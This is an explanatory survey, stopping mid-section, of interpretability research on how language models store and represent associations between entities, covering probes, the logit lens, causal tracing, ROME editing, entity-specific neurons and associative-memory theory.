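# How language models represent associations between entities, and how probes read them out

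## What an entity association is and how activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it also learns associations between entities, which are particular things with names, such as countries, cities, landmarks, people and companies. For example, it may learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, or that a certain executive runs a certain company. These associations leave traces in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of a name. Researchers try to recover the associations from these numbers, and what they recover depends a good deal on which part of the name they look at and how they process the numbers.

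### From a name to a prediction

Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) splits "Eiffel tower" into *Eif*, *fel* and *tower*. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), which studies Meta's Llama models, gives four tokens, *E*, *iff*, *el* and *Tower*. Capitalization can also change the split. Llama-2's tokenizer makes two tokens of "Hawaii" and four of "hawaii".

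Each occurrence of an entity's name in a text is a mention, and the tokens that spell the name are its name span. Most name spans have more than one token. In the news text on which Morand and colleagues tested their method, 87% of mentions had at least two tokens, and the median was three.

Each token becomes a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b). A layer has two parts. Attention lets one token position take in information from others, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$:

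$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector after any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In most studies of entities, an "activation" is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

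Information moves between positions only through attention, so anything the vector at *tower* holds about *Eif* and *fel* came through attention. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The network scores the query at *tower* against the key at each position it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with three tokens, *refund*, *order* and *please*, in which the final position puts about 31% of its weight on the first token, 44% on the second and 25% on itself. A real layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

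After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", most of the probability should go to *France*. The model makes that prediction at *of*, several tokens after the name ends.

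### What the activation at a token can contain

Models of this kind use causal attention, in which a position gives no weight to later positions. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the activation at a token therefore depends only on the text up to and including that token. If the preceding words are the same, the activation at *Eif* is the same whether the text goes on to discuss the tower or the engineer, and the activation at *Paris* is the same in "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas".

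Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle, which is in Seattle. A model cannot add Seattle to the activation at *Space*, because the next word could be "Jam" or "Station". Researchers therefore usually take the activation at the final token of the name, which is called the last-token readout. An entity's attributes also build up at this token over the early and middle layers, a process called enrichment. The main alternative, the mean-span readout, averages the activations over all the tokens of the name.

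Early tokens can still be useful. Feucht and colleagues note that *The*, *E* and *iff* may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower, since few well-known names begin that way. The activation can then hold a good guess about the rest of the name. An early token can also serve as an address. If a text names a person and then assigns them a duty, the activation at the name cannot contain the duty, but *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* points out that a later position may use that activation to look the duty up. Preventing tokens from using later text is a design choice, and *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a variant that, unlike standard models, updates the keys of earlier tokens as the text grows.

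The activation at a word can contain information from earlier words in the prompt. If the prompt reads "On our trip to France we saw the Eiffel Tower", the activation at *Tower* can contain France just because attention copied it from five words back. An experimenter who wants to know what the model learned in training has to keep the answer out of the words before the name.

### Two senses of "association"

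The word covers a relational fact and a distributional tie, which are easy to run together.

A relational fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the country, France). It is true or false, and it has a direction, since the tower is in one country while France has many landmarks. The object depends on the relation as well as the subject. For the Eiffel Tower, the country is France, the city is Paris, the material is iron and the year of completion is 1889.

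A distributional tie is a property of text. Two names have one if they occur together more often than chance would have it, or if they keep similar company, as *Paris* and *Rome* do. The usual measure of the first kind of tie is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

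This number does not specify how the entities are related, and it is the same in both directions. The idea that such counts reveal meaning goes back to the linguists Firth and Harris in the 1950s, and *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes word vectors as an application of this idea.

Two entities can be associated because their names appear together in text or because a fact relates them. The Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty, for example, appear in the same lists of monuments but stand in different countries. The title of *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) draws the same distinction. The two kinds of association usually occur together, because text that states a fact also puts the names side by side. This overlap is the main difficulty in interpreting this research. When a researcher recovers *France* from the activation at *Tower*,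 the activation may reflect the fact or only that the names often appear together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that static word vectors, which involve no computation over context, predict much of the geography that researchers had read out of language models.

### Capital minus country

Evidence that co-occurrence can produce something resembling a relation is older than today's language models. In 2013 a group at Google published a fast way of learning static word vectors, one fixed vector per word. Their skip-gram method, part of the software known as word2vec, adjusts the vectors until each word's vector is good at predicting the words within a few positions of it, and does nothing else. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reported that if one takes the vector for *Madrid*,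 subtracts *Spain* and adds *France*, the nearest word is *Paris*. Put differently, capital minus country is roughly the same vector for every country:

$$v_{\text{Madrid}} - v_{\text{Spain}} \approx v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{France}}$$

Nobody had told the network what a capital was.

Word-vector analogies hold only roughly. When Mikolov and colleagues scored them, they removed the input words from the search, which makes the target easier to hit. Even so, their 300-dimensional vectors got between 40% and 61% of the semantic analogies, which include capitals, right, depending on the training variant. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example of *Paris* minus *France* plus *Italy* giving *Rome*. It found that averaging the offset over ten pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, as one would expect if the individual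 offsets scatter around a common direction.

Later theory explains why the offset exists. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) states that word2vec approximately decomposes the matrix of PMI values. It also recounts two results about the resulting vectors. They must form parallelograms, as in the capital example, if discrete attributes control which words occur together, and they form smooth shapes such as maps if the attributes are continuous, such as latitude and longitude. The distributional sense of association therefore predicts both constant offsets and maps of cities, so finding one inside a language model does not by itself show that the model stores the relation as a fact.

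Mikolov and colleagues merged phrases such as "New York Times" into single tokens before training these vectors. A language model instead has to combine the name's tokens into a representation of the newspaper each time the name appears, and its activations for the same word vary with context.

### The logit lens

The quickest way to read an intermediate activation is to treat it as if it were the last one. The logit lens takes the vector after some middle layer, normalises it (a rescaling that the model also applies before its real output) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

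$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary without labels or fitting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this amounts to deleting the contributions of all the remaining layers, which is a reasonable approximation only if the middle layers represent things in much the same way as the final one. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and much worse on several other models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top-ranked token was often the input token. Their tuned lens first passes the activation through an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector). They fit a separate map for each layer to reproduce the model's final output.

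Both lenses have a further problem with entities because they rank candidates for the next token. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next token is probably *is* or a comma, so *France* can rank low even if the activation contains it. They also output single tokens, so a name that takes several can appear only as a fragment.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe bypasses the vocabulary. The researcher collects activations for many entities, attaches a label or a number to each, and fits a function of the form

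$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. For a number such as latitude, $g$ does nothing; for a class such as country, it is the softmax.

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so with a few hundred cities a linear function can often fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out items, which they did not use to fit it, and information is decodable if the probe predicts it for those items. The choice of held-out items also matters, because if sentences about Lyon appear in both sets, the probe can succeed by recognising Lyon. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test. They studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, and fitted linear maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on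 places in Asia and Africa.

A high score may still reflect what the probe has learned more than what the activation encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which gives every word a random but fixed label from the same set as the real task. A probe can do well on it only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early contextual language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the latter's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is very weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

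*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts this control to geography. It shuffles the targets at random ten times, refits the probe each time, and reports one minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. A perfect probe scores one, and a probe that does no better than the shuffled average scores zero. When every test entity is new, the control provides a baseline for guessing instead of measuring memorisation, because no probe can have memorised a random label for a city it was not fitted on.

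Sakata and colleagues used a shuffle to test whether their maps did more than distinguish cities from countries. They fitted the maps on correct pairs and shuffled only the test labels, among items at the same level of the hierarchy. Accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02, so the maps also distinguished between items at the same level.

### The choices in a readout

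A readout is the whole recipe for getting information out of activations, and each part of it is a decision.

| Choice | Some options for "Eiffel Tower" |
|---|---|
| Token position or span | the last token; the average over the name; a later word, such as *of* in "is in the country of" |
| Layer | any, from the embedding to the last |
| Prompt | the bare name; a sentence around it; a phrase that asks for the location |
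| Map | the unembedding matrix; a linear probe; a nonlinear one |
| Scoring rule | *France* first in the whole vocabulary; *France* ahead of other countries; distance from the true coordinates |

A bad choice of where to read activations can make information look absent. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, probed two models for their next move as they navigated small grid mazes. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20 but depended much more on token position. At a single layer, the same linear probe scored 0.80 on tokens that an automatic measure had identified as rich in directional content and 0.61 on random tokens; guessing would give 0.25 in either case. Similarly, the claim that a model encodes a landmark's country is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the token position and the map from activations to countries.

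### Decodable does not mean used

A probe may recover France from the activation at *Tower* even if the model does not use that activation to produce "France". The information might be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe might be detecting something correlated with the country, such as French spelling. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties even when the model's task does not require them.

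To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, one has to change the activation and watch the output. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, takes the probe's direction $w$ and removes it from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If removing a component makes the model's answers worse, that component mattered. Activation patching swaps a component's activations between two inputs, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and tests whether the answer changes to match.

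In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran both kinds of test on two-layer models they had trained to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. The models may still make some use of depth, since Sharma and colleagues also found signs that it helps steer attention. The models are also very small, so these results may not carry over to larger ones.

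The gap also appears with real entities in larger models. Sakata and colleagues edited the activation at the last token of a name, subtracting the direction for its true category or region and adding the direction for a different one. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy was 0.70 and 65% of edits succeeded. For people in Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was higher, at 0.85, but only 25% of edits succeeded. Random directions of the same length almost never worked in the Llama model, so the successes are good evidence that the directions matter. The failures are harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn about erasure, a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, and an intervention that misses one of them can leave the answer unchanged.

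## What interventions show about where associations are stored

A model's associations must be stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training, because it computes its activations afresh for every prompt. To find out which weights matter, researchers disturb part of the computation while the model answers a factual prompt and check whether it still gives the same answer. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2022 and 2023 and used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are old and small by current standards. Later work supports some of their conclusions and undermines others.

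### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, runs the same prompt three times, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which obscures which landmark the prompt is about. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), this noise cut the probability of *Seattle* from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run uses the noisy embeddings again, but the researcher restores the saved activation at one token and one layer, then lets the model continue. If the probability of *Seattle* recovers, that activation carried enough information about the subject to produce the answer.

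Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the model. The score at each point is the indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $o$ is the correct object, the star marks the noisy subject and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single activation at the last subject token after layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Those were unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there, but the early site at the subject was new. Restoring only the output of the feed-forward networks at the last subject token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with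 1.6 points for attention.

Meng and colleagues also restored activations while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restorations in the lowest layers then stopped working, but those in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The feed-forward networks in between therefore seem essential for processing the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks work as a lookup table, which takes a vector identifying the subject and outputs the subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

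They tested this by trying to rewrite an entry in the table. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward network as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of feed-forward activity at the last token of the subject, and the value $v_*$ is a vector optimised to make the model output a new object. The edit is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

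where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps to leave other entries alone, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for the purpose, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new object for 96.4% of reworded prompts. It still preferred the correct object for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the early site.

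### Enrichment and the three-step account

A causal trace shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that route in the same two models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" followed by *Apple*.

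Geva and colleagues first used attention knockout. They set the attention scores from the final position to chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. They blocked several layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), because information blocked at one layer might already have crossed at another. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. They saw this pattern for different orders of subject and relation in the sentence.

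To see what a subject's activation contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 top-ranked tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after common words and word fragments are removed. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they measured. The averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the layers add most of the related vocabulary. They call this build-up enrichment. For Iron Man, the list at layer 40 included *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token over ten consecutive early layers reduced the rate by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

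The attributes rate, however, mixes the two senses of association, because it counts any token that appears in text about the subject, whether or not a fact connects them. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes *Indonesia* and *Jakarta* but also *Thailand* and *Bangkok*. Enrichment measured this way is good evidence that the activation at the end of a name encodes related words, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes Sukarno's country from its neighbours. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise in the rate. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole rise, partly because the rate was still rising in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

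The third step is extraction. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the vector that attention added to the final position in at least one layer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this figure to 30.2%. Giving attention an early, unenriched version of the subject also reduced extraction by up to half. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so attention was picking out one attribute among many. Many answers could have ranked much higher than that average, but a logit lens showing only the top few tokens would have missed at least some answers that the model was about to use.

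Some associations also seem to be stored in the attention heads. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The account of feed-forward networks as a lookup table is therefore incomplete, even for the two models it was first based on.

### The same questions in newer models

The last subject token matters in newer models too, but which components have the most effect there varies. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar early feed-forward effects, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the early attention layers had the larger effect. The DeepSeek model they feature is a distilled Qwen, so this is probably one exception rather than two. Their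 tests also disagreed about the role of early attention in these models. Corrupting those layers again after a restoration made little difference, and the evidence for attention comes partly from a separate test that zeroes five layers at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both the early and the late site in all four models it traces. In the masked diffusion models among them, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, the peak is weaker and recall is more spread out.

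In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first found the earliest layer from which they could freeze the subject's activation and the model could still answer. Then they tested which earlier layers the model needed. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's activation through only a few of those layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered *German*, it did not need the skipped layers.

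For most facts, the answer was available by the early to middle layers, as older work would suggest. But reaching it usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one other set of layers, longer and deeper, also worked. This makes it hard to say that a fact is stored in one layer.

The answer sometimes forms at other positions as well as at the name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. In four open-weight models, the date influences the answer by two routes. First, it changes the activation at the last subject token, which is possible only if the date comes before the name. Second, the final position attends to the date directly, and the feed-forward networks there use it to make the right object more likely. Both routes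 contribute to the answer for most queries, and their effects are additive.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

In a test on 652 facts in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether editing that layer would succeed. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. At layer 6, where ROME edits to that model are usually made, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

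ROME's average success score in these tests was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left almost no variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues then tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came from a deliberately artificial task in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in tracing.

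Hase and colleagues think tracing can still show where activations carry information about the fact, but that editing depends on where a change can override that information. A single edit may outweigh what several other layers contribute. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored at that step. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed across much of the network.

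The finding about tokens has held up better than the finding about layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But they note that nobody had tested this for individual facts, as they did for layers. The token finding is also more useful for choosing where to read an activation.

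### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

A more basic objection is that we don't know what the edited weights contain. In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that two to five "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward networks hold a given fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search for a rule of grammar and found neurons just as easily. In BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks, one neuron responded to *this* and *that* and another to *these* and *those*. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made *scattered* less likely, which can go with a singular noun but tends to occur with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to follow co-occurrence at least as much as grammar. Switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

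Niu and colleagues then tested ROME with questions that anyone who had learned the new fact could answer. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with *Rome*, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with *Italy*. Another edit made it complete a prompt about whom to see for a toothache with *lawyer*, but it still produced *dentist* when the prompt said "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns" and that calling these knowledge is a mistake.

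In the Canada example, ROME may still have edited the right place. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. If the model stores the two directions separately, an edit in the right place should change only one of them. Even so, the model would be storing less than people mean by knowing the fact.

The toothache example is harder to answer. ROME locates the entry to edit using the activation at the end of the subject, so a different name for the same thing can produce a different key and miss the edit. If the middle layers had one entry per thing, regardless of its name, the edit should have carried over to the other name.

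### Single neurons tied to entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, by Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), examines whether a model has something like one entry per entity. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Yona and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity regardless of the question about it, whereas Dai and colleagues had looked for neurons tied to one fact.

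They took 200 popular entities, among them 82 places and 48 people, and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation and expressed it as $z$, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

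which favours neurons that respond strongly and about equally to all the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the entities. The ranking always produces a winner, though, so this alone does not show that the neurons do anything.

In the first causal test, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number. When they did this to the Obama neuron, a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In this test, 131 of the 200 entities had a neuron whose suppression damaged recall of facts about that entity without severely degrading the model's output.

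The second test did the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with *X*, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave *X* the average activation of many entities, and then switched on one entity's neuron, such as Obama's. They used 109 questions for which the model had the answer among its top five tokens when it saw the real name. Switching on the right neuron put a correct answer in the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average activation alone. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result, but the gap is very large.

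The same neuron usually came out on top for misspellings of Barack Obama, for both "FBI" and its full form, and for Paris in several scripts. That is some evidence against the view that early neurons respond only to particular strings of tokens. It fits less well with a few pairs in the published list of neurons:

- Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, and both pass the suppression test.
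- Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one too, and again both pass.
- Troy and Helen of Troy share a third, but only Troy passes.

The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the method takes its reading at that word, so these neurons may be responding partly to the word itself. An empire and its modern successor could plausibly share an identity, but a city and a football club should not. The last word cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. Still, the 131 successes are entities, not distinct neurons, and some of the neurons are less specific than the name "entity cell" suggests.

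The results also depend heavily on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but other model families did much worse, especially on the second test.

| Model | Entities passing suppression (of 200) | Of those, passing activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
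| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points, which identify the entity so that later parts of the network can supply the facts. This account would fit the several further steps that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen3. Even in Qwen2.5, the experiment does not show that the Paris neuron itself stores the association between Paris and France.

### Directions for known and unknown entities

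The activation at the end of a name can also indicate whether the model can recall facts about the entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each direction was active at the last token of known and unknown names, and kept the directions that separated the two for all four types of entity.

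One direction responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The best directions are in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model, later than most of the entity neurons in Qwen2.5.

To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers steered it by adding one of them to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly, but still made the model invent a birthplace or similar detail for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects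 were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering also affected the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. Certain attention heads in Gemma move attributes from the name to the final position, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered their attention even to famous names. The facts may then remain in the activation at the name without reaching the final position, so a probe at the name might find a country missing from the model's answer.

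The added steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so they may have pushed the model into states that it rarely reaches by itself. Random directions from the same dictionary served as a control. A search also may not find an equally clear signal for every kind of failure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 dictionary features in a small model and found one that produces the opening word of a refusal. The same search on wrong answers found only features for topic, phrasing and format.

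### What interventions and probes can each show

Interventions can show whether the model's answer depends on the information at a given token, which a probe alone cannot. Attention knockout can also show at which layers that information moves to the final position, and these may not be the layers where a probe scores highest.

But interventions are limited because they need an output to measure. Most of these studies kept only prompts that the model already completed correctly, and several scored only the first token of the answer. A probe can test for a property that the prompt isn't meant to elicit, such as a city's latitude, for thousands of names at every layer. It can also detect information that the model has but does not output, as may happen when steering stops the attention heads from collecting it.

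Null results from probes and interventions are both hard to interpret. A linear probe can miss information encoded in a nonlinear form, and backups like those Hochman and colleagues found can hide an intervention's effect. A successful edit is also ambiguous, because ROME could change GPT-J's answers by editing almost any layer, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

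## What small trained models show about how associations are stored

Editing experiments leave it unclear what a large model's weights contain, partly because nobody knows exactly which facts the model saw in training or how those facts relate to one another. Some researchers therefore train very small transformers (networks of the attention and feed-forward layers described above), often with only one layer, on invented facts. They know every fact in the training data and can choose the facts at random, so that no fact gives a clue to any other.

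Work on small trained models has produced two accounts of how associations are stored. In the associative-memory account, the vector for France is an arbitrary label, and the network's weights link that label to Paris. In the geometric account, the vector for France already contains Paris, along with the euro and its other attributes, and the network only selects the one relevant to the prompt. A linear probe on the embedding of *France*, before any layer has processed it, should therefore recover Paris under the geometric account and do no better than chance under the associative one.

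### Facts in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, begin with a single matrix. Every input $x$, such as a country, has a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and every output $y$, such as a city, has another, $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the correct output for $x$, the matrix is

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

To look up France, one multiplies $W$ by $e_{\text{France}}$ and finds the output vector that best matches the result. The France term returns the vector for Paris unscaled, because a vector of length one has a dot product of one with itself. Each other term adds a little noise, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

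Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with $d^2$ weights can store about $d^2$ pairs in this way, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an output. With exactly perpendicular vectors it could store only $d$ pairs, since only $d$ such vectors fit into $d$ dimensions. Tolerating some noise therefore lets the matrix store many more pairs. A feed-forward network can also store a number of pairs roughly proportional to its number of weights.

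To bring in relations, Nichani and colleagues study a task in which each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random filler, and the model has to produce the answer. They give two solutions:

- Attention alone can do it. It maps *France* to the sum of all its answers (Paris and the euro) and *capital* to the sum of all capitals (Paris and Tokyo). Paris is the only answer on both lists, so it gets the highest score.
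- Attention can instead add the vectors for *France* and *capital*, and the feed-forward network then looks up the sum.

In either case, the number of weights must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A counting argument shows that no method can do much better if the facts are random and the entity vectors do not depend on them. When Nichani and colleagues trained models on the task, the number of facts the models could store grew linearly with the number of parameters. A model with a smaller feed-forward network could compensate with more attention weights. This is consistent with evidence from Geva and colleagues that some attention heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also store associations.

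Later work has made these memories more efficient and more realistic. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) shows that ordinary training can reach near-optimal capacity under certain conditions. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula for a feed-forward network that needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction to store the same number of facts. They also found that a network can store every fact correctly and still work badly inside a transformer, because attention passes it a slightly noisy version of the subject. To tolerate that noise, the network must score the right answer clearly higher than the alternatives, and this gap shrinks if the entity vectors cluster together. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found that the arrangement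 of the object vectors also affects how many facts fit. Language models give similar vectors to similar entities, so the random vectors in the basic theory are a favourable case.

### Facts in the subject's own vector

Training adjusts a language model's embeddings along with its other weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows what this allows a model to do.

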